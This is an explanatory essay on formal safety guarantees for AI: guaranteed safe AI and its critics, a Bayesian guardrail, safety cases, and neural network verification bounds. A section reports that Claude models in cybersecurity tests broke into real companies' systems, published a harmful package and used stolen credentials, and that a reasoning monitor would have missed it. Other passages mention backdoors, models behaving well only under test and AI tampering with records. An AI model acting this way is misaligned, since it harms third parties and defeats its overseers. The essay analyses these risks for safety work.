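The main dispute is about a proposal called guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

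Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and that any description of the physical world in symbols will be "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain". When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the landing or what a defective transistor might do. Dickson would find it much more reasonable to use formal models to roughly estimate failure rates, but he objects to presenting the results as guarantees.

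DNA synthesis is one of the disputed examples. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using an AI to verify that each requested sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating an entire human body from measurements that nobody can make.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, calls the choice between certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy, because a proof can also establish that a probability is at most 1 per cent. The world model does not have to be exact either. For example, it can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, which means it allows for everything the real system might do, and usually more.

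For DNA, the reply proposes comparing every protein that a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. This check requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. It would err on the side of caution, since it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The reply concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

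This answers the point about simulating bodies well, but the check certifies a substitute property narrower than the danger. A sequence might code for a toxin that harms people without any virus entering their cells, or for a virus that kills wheat. Dalrymple and colleagues' own specification covers toxic chemicals as well as pathogens. A regulator who treated the check as proof that a sequence is harmless would be relying on an unsound method, however accurate the protein calculations were.

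Another co-author, commenting below the reply, describes a simpler rule under which the machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof then has to show only that the machine makes no others, and the board decides which sequences are safe.

The two sides disagree about whether anyone can know that a model of the physical world is sound, which no theorem about the model can settle. Neither side worries much about how tight a bound is. A sound overapproximation is deliberately loose, and its defenders do not ask for a proof of how loose it is. The reply also limits the proposal to areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. This leaves out many of the systems for which developers are now writing safety cases.

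### What the scale of verifiers measures

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Ad hoc tests, then standardised tests |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, at level 5 using the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever, at level 7 starting where failures seem likeliest |
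| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Level 9 requires the true probability of failure to be no higher than the verifier's figure, but the two need not be close. If a system fails once in a million uses, a verifier that proves a limit of one in 700,000 reaches level 9, and so does one that proves a limit of one in two. A one-sided bound therefore qualifies even if nobody knows its approximation factor, as it does under the aviation standard DO-333.

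World models and specifications have separate scales. A level 1 world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, while a level 4 world model is a simplification formally verified against the laws of physics. If a level 9 verifier is combined with a level 1 world model, the resulting proof applies to the simulator and may show very little about the world.

### A correct proof in a doubtful model

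A footnote in the same paper gives a simple way to calculate what doubts about a world model do to a guarantee. Suppose that a verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

If ε is 0.001 and the plan has 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.37. Even with no error or slack in the proof, the chance of failure could be as high as 63 per cent. Guaranteeing a 95 per cent probability of safety over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in 20,000.

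Computational slack hardly changes this result. Suppose the plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing even if the model is right, and a fast method overstates this chance by a factor of 1.5. Adding the exact figure to the doubt about the model gives a total chance of failure of at most 63.3 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent using the approximate figure.

The slack matters more, however, when the model is very good. If ε is one in a billion, errors in the model add at most 0.0001 percentage points to the risk over 1,000 steps, while the factor of 1.5 raises the total from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. The factor is trivial only when uncertainty about the model is much larger than the calculated risk. That is probably the usual situation for general-purpose AI, but it may not be for a simple controller in familiar surroundings.

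The formula also assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, whatever happened at earlier steps. An error rate of 0.1 per cent of runs at each step could mean that a different 0.1 per cent is affected each time, so that every run has had an error after 1,000 steps. It could also mean that the same 0.1 per cent of runs contain all the errors and the other 99.9 per cent are safe. The proof about the plan gives no information about which is true.

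Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. With ε at 0.001, the guarantee is 99 per cent after ten steps, but it falls to 37 per cent after a hundred such periods unless someone checks the model in between. They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is inaccurate and handing control to a simpler backup if any appear.

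A safety guarantee holds only if the model behind it is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is therefore unfair to object that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But monitoring can help only if the model's errors become visible before they cause harm.

### A bound that considers many models

An AI system could also consult many models of the world instead of relying on one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks each of the AI's proposed actions and blocks any whose probability of harm might be too high.

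They compare the method to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. If the committee always adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, it never underestimates the danger, but it may block nearly everything because one member has an absurd theory.

The guardrail therefore drops theories that the data have made implausible. It ranks theories by their posterior probability (their probability given the data) and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories.

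Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, meaning its weight before any data came in.

Suppose there are four theories, each with a prior probability of 0.25.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted probability of harm |
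|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

If α is 0.04, the guardrail drops theory D and reports a 20 per cent chance of harm. But this α guarantees the bound with a probability of just under 84 per cent. To guarantee it with a probability of 95 per cent, α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The guardrail then keeps theory D, and the reported chance of harm rises to 90 per cent. The average chance of harm over all four theories, weighted by their probabilities, is less than 4 per cent.

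A version that is easier to compute multiplies each theory's estimate by its probability, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. Here this gives 0.018/0.0125 = 1.44, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. This looseness comes from not knowing which theory is right, so a faster computer can't remove it, though more data might.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent choosing among ten actions, any of which could cause an explosion if its reward was too high. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was small, and when α was large it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so a 95 per cent guarantee would have required an α below about 0.00005.

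The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list. If it is missing, all the remaining theories might predict that a dangerous action is safe. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power can bring the estimated probabilities closer to the correct ones. This reduces the computational error but doesn't add a missing theory.

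Data may not distinguish the true theory from a false one, even when the true theory is on the list. For example, one theory might predict when harm happens and another might predict when someone records it. The two agree as long as the records are accurate. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories. It can then block the AI's first attempt to falsify the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

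In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for its errors. If someone proved that the network never understates the probability of harm by more than a factor of 1.5, the guardrail could multiply its estimate by 1.5 before deciding. This is an inference, not part of their proposal.

### Tests underestimate harm by an unknown factor

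Most evidence about the safety of current AI systems comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and from tests of dangerous capabilities. Both show that a system can do at least as much harm as the testers found. Deriving an upper limit from that result requires a proven bound on how many times greater the worst possible harm could be, and red-teaming doesn't provide one.

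One reason is that somebody could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. Testers who tried ordinary inputs would find no harm, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so no factor can cover every model if testers only try inputs. Testers can also miss more ordinary failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Bengio adds that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

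Repeated trials can give an upper limit on how often a system fails, but only under assumptions about future use. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without failing. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about three failures per million miles.

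Statistics thus gives a known margin for the limited number of miles, but none for a change in conditions. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. How much worse the car would then do cannot be estimated from the original million miles.

### A simulation connected to the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model was asked to find hidden information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

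In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The false assumption also affected how people interpreted the incidents. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was simulated. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this explanation despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence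 was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

Nobody had offered a formal proof about these tests, so they are not an example of a failed proof. But suppose a safety case had proved that an attack in the exercise could damage at most 20 simulated machines, or 30 if the guarantee was off by a factor of 1.5. Neither number would have measured the danger to real companies, so checking the network connection would have been far more useful than improving the bound.

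Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and says it found no warning of such severe misbehaviour in its checks before release. It has since recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, where the rates could be higher or lower.

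### How safety cases handle doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby object that guaranteed safe AI covers only three of their eight steps: describing the environment, writing safety requirements, and verification. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, checking the requirements against the hazards, or the overall safety case. They consider these the most difficult and failure-prone parts.

Proponents of this view developed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes doubts part of the safety case. A doubt about any part of the argument, such as "the test environment may be connected to the internet", is called a defeater. The developer must refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The argument is finished when nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion.

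Assurance 2.0 also separates what someone measured from the useful claim they want to make. For the road signs, the measured claim is that the certified radius is 0.10, and the useful claim is that vandals can't make the car miss a stop sign. The sticker is a defeater for the step from the first claim to the second. An approximation factor would belong to the measured claim, and would raise no doubt if the developer stated it correctly. This application to approximate guarantees is an inference.

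In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to part of a case arguing that an AI system is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, each component needed about 99.3 per cent confidence, since seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to 4.9 per cent. If one component reached only 97 per cent, the other six would need almost 99.7 per cent each.

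Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. They suggest several different arguments for the same claim might help. Their calculation treats the components as independent, and its input probabilities are themselves judgements.

They also distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim, much as a forecaster can give a 70 per cent chance of rain and separately say how reliable the forecast is. An error of a known factor changes the stated probability, whereas doubt about the world model lowers confidence in the claim. For example, if the exact failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a developer using an approximate method may be able to claim only 1.5 in 1,000, but can be just as confident in that claim.

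Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for frontier AI that rely mainly on tests made shortly before release. In the template that Barrett and colleagues used, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. Feakins and colleagues want developers to look for hazards from before they build a system until they retire it. A hazard log records each hazard and what the developer is doing about it, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the risk that remains. For Anthropic's tests, such a log could have listed an accidental internet connection and named someone to check for it before each run.

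Neither approach can prove that the list of doubts is complete, since people can only record hazards they have thought of. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that outsiders also look for flaws in the safety case. Outside review might well have exposed the internet connection, which is an obvious thing to check, but it offers less protection against a danger nobody has imagined.

### What can be said for a known factor

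Someone who favours approximate guarantees can accept nearly all of this criticism. An exact method relies on the same specification, world model and evidence as an approximate one, so a wrong assumption undermines both. The criticism is therefore a reason to trust guarantees less, but not to insist on exact ones. It may even favour approximation, because a faster method leaves developers more time to look for missing hazards.

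A developer can also state a known factor and plan for it. As with the certified radius, they can be certain of passing by building to a standard that is stricter by that factor. The factor itself uses up none of the 5 per cent of doubt in Barrett and colleagues' example, though the chance of a mistake in the proof or the software uses up some. A developer cannot plan in this way for a hazard that is missing from the list.

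## Proved factors and measured gaps in neural network verification

Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can approximate a network's true robustness radius to within a constant factor. Jordan and Dimakis studied the Lipschitz constant, which is at least as hard to approximate. For networks with one hidden layer, however, a fast method can approximate a close relative of the Lipschitz constant to within a constant factor. For deeper networks, researchers measure the gap between the certified and true values separately for each network.

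### A Lipschitz bound with a proved factor

A ReLU unit passes changes through when it is on and blocks them when it is off, so a network's steepness at any input depends only on which units are on. The Lipschitz constant is the greatest steepness over all the on-off patterns that inputs can produce. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) studies the formal Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest steepness over all on-off patterns, including those that no input produces. It is never below the true constant, so a certificate based on it is sound.

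Computing the formal constant is still NP-hard. For networks with one hidden layer, a semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound on it in polynomial time, with a proved factor that depends on how one measures a change to the input:

- If an attacker may change every input number by up to a fixed amount, the bound is less than 1.783 times the formal constant. The exact factor is a number called Grothendieck's constant.
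- If the change may have up to a fixed Euclidean length, the bound is at most √(π/2) times the formal constant, or about 1.25 times. This follows from the π/2 theorem, which applies to the square of the steepness.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows where the slack comes from. Let its output be

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Write t₁ = 1 if the first unit is on and t₁ = −1 if it is off, and likewise t₂ for the second unit. If each input changes by a small amount, the output changes by at most that amount times

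½(|t₁ + t₂ + 2| + |t₁ − t₂|).

This equals 2 if at least one unit is on and 0 if both are off, so the formal constant is 2. Each of the four patterns occurs for some input, so the true Lipschitz constant is also 2.

The relaxation replaces t₁ and t₂ with arrows of length 1 that can point in any direction, and the number 2 with an arrow of length 2 in a fixed direction. Absolute values become lengths. The formula is largest when the two short arrows point 45 degrees to either side of the long one. The sum of the three arrows then has length 2 + √2, and the difference between the two short arrows has length √2, so the formula gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. This bound is too high by a factor of 1.207, well below the proved limit of 1.783.

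Both factors are probably the best that a fast method can achieve. For Euclidean changes, the evidence is the hardness result by Briët and colleagues that also limits fast methods for matrix cubes. For changes to every input, the corresponding result also assumes the unique games conjecture, which holds that a certain constraint puzzle is NP-hard to solve even approximately.

These hardness results concern matrices, but they also apply to the formal constant. This is an inference from the definitions, using a construction that gives every hidden unit a twin with the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight. Turning on only the unit adds its effect, and turning on only the twin subtracts it. The on-off patterns therefore cover every choice of signs in the matrix problem.

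If each twin also turns on at the same inputs as its partner, the two cancel and the network outputs zero for every input. Its true Lipschitz constant is then zero, while its formal constant can be a million. The computed bound is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.783 of the formal constant, but the formal constant can be arbitrarily far from the true one.

### Why a refusal proves so little

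Suppose the score for the correct label leads by 1 and the relaxation gives a Lipschitz bound of 10 for that lead. No change smaller than 0.1 can alter the label, so the certified radius is 0.1. By the theorem, the formal constant is at least 10/1.783 ≈ 5.61. Even the exact formal constant would therefore certify a radius of at most 1/5.61 ≈ 0.178.

If a standard requires 0.15, the developer may still succeed by computing the formal constant exactly. If it requires 0.20, even the exact constant won't be enough, and the developer has to try a different method. The factor helps the developer make that choice, but it doesn't show that the network falls short of 0.20, because the steepest on-off pattern may never occur, or may occur only for inputs that look nothing like the image in question.

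The stability certificate for masses and springs had the same weakness. Developers also get only a weaker guarantee. A network whose formal constant is at most 5.61 is certain to receive a certified radius of 0.1, but robustness alone does not ensure this.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They compared its bounds on the Lipschitz constant with the greatest steepness found at 200,000 random inputs, which can't exceed the true constant.

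| Network | Upper bound | Greatest steepness found | Ratio | Proved factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 units | 185.18 | 175.24 | 1.06 | 1.783 |
| One hidden layer, 256 units | 425.04 | 306.98 | 1.38 | 1.783 |
| 8 layers, 64 units in each | 8,327.2 | 1,130.6 | 7.37 | none |

A check of all 65,536 on-off patterns in the smallest network gave a formal constant of 175.24. This matches the steepness found by sampling, so the formal constant equals the true one here and using the substitute property loses no precision.

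For the network with 256 units, the proved factor implies only that the formal constant is at least 425.04/1.783 ≈ 238, while sampling shows that it is at least 307. The measured gap is therefore more informative than the proved factor. It also limits how far 425.04 can be from the true Lipschitz constant, which the proved factor does not.

The deepest network has no proved factor, because its steepness involves products of many on-off choices. But the relaxation is far better than the simplest alternative, which is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their separate constants. For this network, multiplying the layers' constants gives about 82 million, roughly 73,000 times the greatest steepness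 found.

Knowing the best possible factor can also help expose mistakes. Wang and colleagues proved that one version of LipSDP, an earlier program for Euclidean changes, computes the same bound as their own relaxation for networks with one hidden layer, so it has the same factor. Another version seemed more precise, but a different team showed that its results were not always upper bounds. A regulator who accepted them could have passed an unsafe network. Wang and colleagues observe that the difficulty of improving on √(π/2) already hinted that something might be wrong.

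### How verifiers tighten a bound

Most verifiers use bound propagation and branch-and-bound rather than a single Lipschitz constant. Bound propagation works out what range of values each layer can produce, and branch-and-bound splits the problem whenever the resulting bounds are too loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main methods, and the network with two hidden units is small enough to try them by hand. Suppose both inputs can range from −1 to 1 and the output must stay below 2.5.

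With interval bound propagation, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU unit outputs between 0 and 2, and the network's output is at most 4. This bound is too high because the first unit outputs 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1.

A method called CROWN keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. For y between −2 and 2, the upper line is y/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives

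(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. The x₂ terms have cancelled, which cannot happen with intervals. A refinement called α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to get the tightest result.

The answer is still "unknown", because the bound of 3 is above the limit of 2.5. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is off, the output is that of the second unit, which is at most 2. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again. The output is exactly 2x₁ when both units are on and x₁ + x₂ when only the first is on. Neither can exceed 2, so the output is below 2.5 in every case, which proves the property.

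| Method | Proved upper limit on the output |
|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 4 |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 3 |
| Semidefinite Lipschitz bound | 2.414 |
| Branch-and-bound | 2 |

The Lipschitz bound does well here because the output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and the network is equally steep wherever a unit is on. It would usually do worse on a large network, where a single Lipschitz constant has to hold even at the steepest point.

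An attack finds a lower bound on the maximum by trying specific inputs. Here, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives an output of 2, so the maximum is at least 2. Branch-and-bound shows that it is also at most 2, so it is exactly 2. If the verifier had run out of time after computing the linear bound of 3, the measured gap would have been from 2 to 3.

Splitting can take exponential time, because each split can double the number of cases. In 2019, researchers found that even the tightest relaxation that treats each unit separately left a large gap on many networks, which they called a "convex relaxation barrier". Modern verifiers overcome this barrier by splitting and by adding constraints that link several units. They compute bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

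### What verifiers can now decide

Researchers compare these programs in a yearly competition, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, 8 teams competed on 16 sets of problems in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 11 teams and 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

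α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 competition, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. One set of problems concerns 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. When researchers first checked these networks' properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each problem in this set.

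A deliberately simple entry gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. It tries an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if these are inconclusive. It proved only 544 properties, but found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the simple program ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer sets, and because the designers of several sets had removed the problems that CROWN could solve easily.

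The results don't include approximation factors, and most of these problems don't need one, because a verifier has either proved the property or found a counterexample, which leaves no gap to bound. A factor could matter only for the 6 per cent of problems that the best program left undecided, and most of those involve deep networks for which nobody has proved a factor.

Errors in the software are a separate concern. The organisers recorded one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the program in fourth place. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 problems and had no such errors recorded, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers want every program to eventually produce a proof that others can check, which would also suit a regulator.

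Because computers round numbers, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of the problem by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem. One program could correctly prove a property while another presented a counterexample valid only for the loosened version, and both could count as right. The 2026 competition required a counterexample's input to satisfy the original limits exactly. If its output satisfied the specification only to within 0.0001, the program still received its points, but the counterexample no longer counted as evidence against another program's proof.

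### Brackets for whole networks

An attack and a certificate can also bound, from above and below, the share of images on which a network is robust. For seven-layer image classifiers, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured the share of images whose labels survived a strong attack and the share for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the label. The true share lies between the two.

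| Images | Allowed change to each value | Survived the attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Photographs in 200 categories (TinyImageNet) | 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The gaps are all below 3.5 percentage points. A regulator could pass that network if the requirement were robustness on 60 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and could reject it if the requirement were 70 per cent, but could not decide at 67 per cent. The certificates cover only the images tested, so a claim about future images would also need a statistical argument.

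These gaps are small because Melis and colleagues trained the networks to be easy to verify, penalising them when interval bounds could not rule out a wrong label. Earlier research found, surprisingly, that training with loose interval bounds produces more certifiable networks than training with tighter relaxations. One explanation is that tighter relaxations make the training problem harder to optimise.

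The same architecture can be almost impossible to verify if developers train it differently. Melis and colleagues also trained networks solely to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one such network resisted the attack on 72.41 per cent of images, more than the certifiable network did. But α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds each. That sample is small, and a network certifiable on 26 per cent of images would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. Even so, a bracket from somewhere near zero to 72 per cent is too wide to be of much use.

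A proved factor would be most valuable for a network like this one, because the regulator has learned so little from measurement. But this network has seven layers, and the known factors for Lipschitz bounds apply only to networks with one hidden layer. In practice, the developer's best option is to train a network that is easier to verify. The certifiable network was less accurate, though, labelling 79.21 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.67 per cent for the one trained only to resist attacks. At 8/255 the difference was almost 20 percentage points.

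Verifiers leave some cases undecided even on networks trained for certification. One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from six such networks. The organiser who proposed it had first run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and the timeout rate ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across networks.

Two of the six networks differ only in width. The verifier proved the narrower one robust on 66.04 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and the wider one on 60.28 per cent, but it ran out of time on 6.58 and 14.33 per cent of images respectively. The true shares therefore lie between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent for the narrower network, and between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent for the wider one. Either could be the more robust, though a regulator who compared only the proved shares would consider the narrower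 network safer. The figures also imply that the verifier found counterexamples for about 11 per cent of images on each network, so the wider one's lower score comes from unfinished proofs and not from known failures.

A safety case should report both the lower and upper bounds, because comparing systems by the certified figure alone may rank them by how easy they are to verify.

### How far this is from language models

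The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 problems for this network range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The largest language models whose weights are public have a trillion parameters or more, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Frontier developers generally don't publish the sizes of their models.

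Parameter counts can be misleading, because some of the competition's large networks have very few inputs, including a set with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The competition's vision transformers are a better comparison, since language models are also transformers. They have at most 76,000 parameters, and a trillion is about 13 million times as many. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The problems allow each pixel value to change by only 1/255, and the networks label about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

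The competition includes problems about text, but they don't require verifying the language model itself. In one set, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units decides whether, for example, a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers rephrased each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The verifier checks that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. This is a substitute for checking every possible rephrasing, since one that the designers didn't think of could fall outside the box.

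Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed almost 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, although its weights take up only about 4 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each needed. For deeper networks, however, dividing the work this way meant that their program had to use intervals for some intermediate layers. The bounds were still sound but differed from the originals by up to 5.6 for a network with four layers and by up to 792 for one with six. Another way of dividing the work kept the bounds identical but saved less memory.

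Intervals become looser with depth because each layer's calculation treats related quantities as independent. For example, suppose attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words, averages two values that both equal 5, with weights that add up to 1. The result is always 5. But if a change to the input could move each weight anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, intervals allow both weights to be 0.3 or both to be 0.7, and give a range from 3 to 7. The next layer starts from this range and widens it further.

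Layer normalisation limits this growth, but the limit is too loose to be useful. It shifts and rescales a list of d numbers so that their average is 0 and their average square is 1, so none can be further from 0 than √(d − 1). *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this fact to limit the width of the bounds at each layer, however deep the network. For GPT-2 small, an early language model with 768 numbers per word, the limit is about 27.7 before any learned rescaling, while typical values are around 1. The limit is the same for a tiny change to the input as for a large one. A verifier that could prove only this limit would be sound but could certify almost nothing.

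In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed tighter linear bounds for transformers, using adjustable parameters. These bounds verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and their advantage grew with network depth. However, they don't provide an approximation factor, and such methods are still usually tested on small transformers.

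The choice of architecture may help more than a better verifier. Recurrent networks read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carry a summary forward. For the gated networks in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), the interval around this summary grew geometrically with each token, even though the true effect of the initial change shrank. For Mamba and a related design, the interval and the true effect shrank together. At every step, these designs multiply each number in the summary by a factor that is never negative, so there are no cancellations for the intervals to miss. A developer who wants guarantees over long texts has a reason to prefer such a design, though a narrow interval around the summary doesn't by itself show that the model's answers are safe.

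## When a factor matters: how harm scales and how errors combine

Suppose a method may understate a system's risk by a factor of 2, and nobody knows how to make it more accurate. This error hardly matters for some systems but makes the guarantee useless for others, depending on how fast harm grows beyond the certified value and what else the safety case combines with that value.

### Harm in proportion and harm that jumps

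If engineers estimate that an aircraft part fails once in a billion flight hours, an error of a factor of 2 means that it may fail twice in that time. A fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would then have a failure every five years on average instead of every ten. The harm at most doubles, and a regulator can allow for this by limiting the estimated rate to half the tolerable rate.

The same factor makes a high probability useless as an upper bound. If a method reports a 0.6 chance of failure and may understate it by a factor of 2, the true chance could be as high as 1. The bound is different if the factor applies to the chance of success. The reported chance of success is 0.4, so if the method overstates it by at most a factor of 2, the system succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time.

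A regulator can't judge how much a known factor of error in the risk per step matters without knowing how many steps the system will take. A system with an independent 0.0001 risk of failure at each step has a 1 per cent chance of failing within 100 steps, and doubling the risk per step raises this to 2 per cent. Over 10,000 steps, the same doubling raises the chance of failure from 63 to 86 per cent. The chance of getting through without a failure falls from 37 to 14 per cent, because doubling a small risk per step roughly squares that chance.

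Some harms increase sharply at a threshold. If each person with a disease infects 0.8 others on average, one case leads to five in total and the outbreak dies out. If the true figure is 10 per cent higher, the total is about eight. If it is 25 per cent higher, each case leads to one more on average and the expected total has no limit. If the estimate were 0.4, the same 25 per cent error would matter little, because the total would rise only from 1.7 cases to 2.

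A loosened requirement is therefore acceptable only if no threshold lies between the strict value and the loosened one. Often nobody knows where the threshold is, which is a good reason to err toward a stricter requirement.

### An attacker can aim at the gap

Suppose a standard requires an image classifier to have a true radius of 0.10, a regulator accepts 0.08, and only one in a million of the alterations between those sizes changes the label. Accepting the smaller radius adds very little to the risk of accidents, because camera noise would almost never cause a mistake. But an attacker who finds one such alteration can use it every time, so the risk from an attack may go from zero to near certainty.

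*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes another way to loosen a guarantee, for which this difference is even clearer. It keeps the radius but allows the network to be wrong on a small share ρ of the alterations within it. If ρ is 0.01 and alterations occur at random, the network errs at most 1 per cent of the time. The guarantee does not protect against an attacker, who can choose alterations from that 1 per cent.

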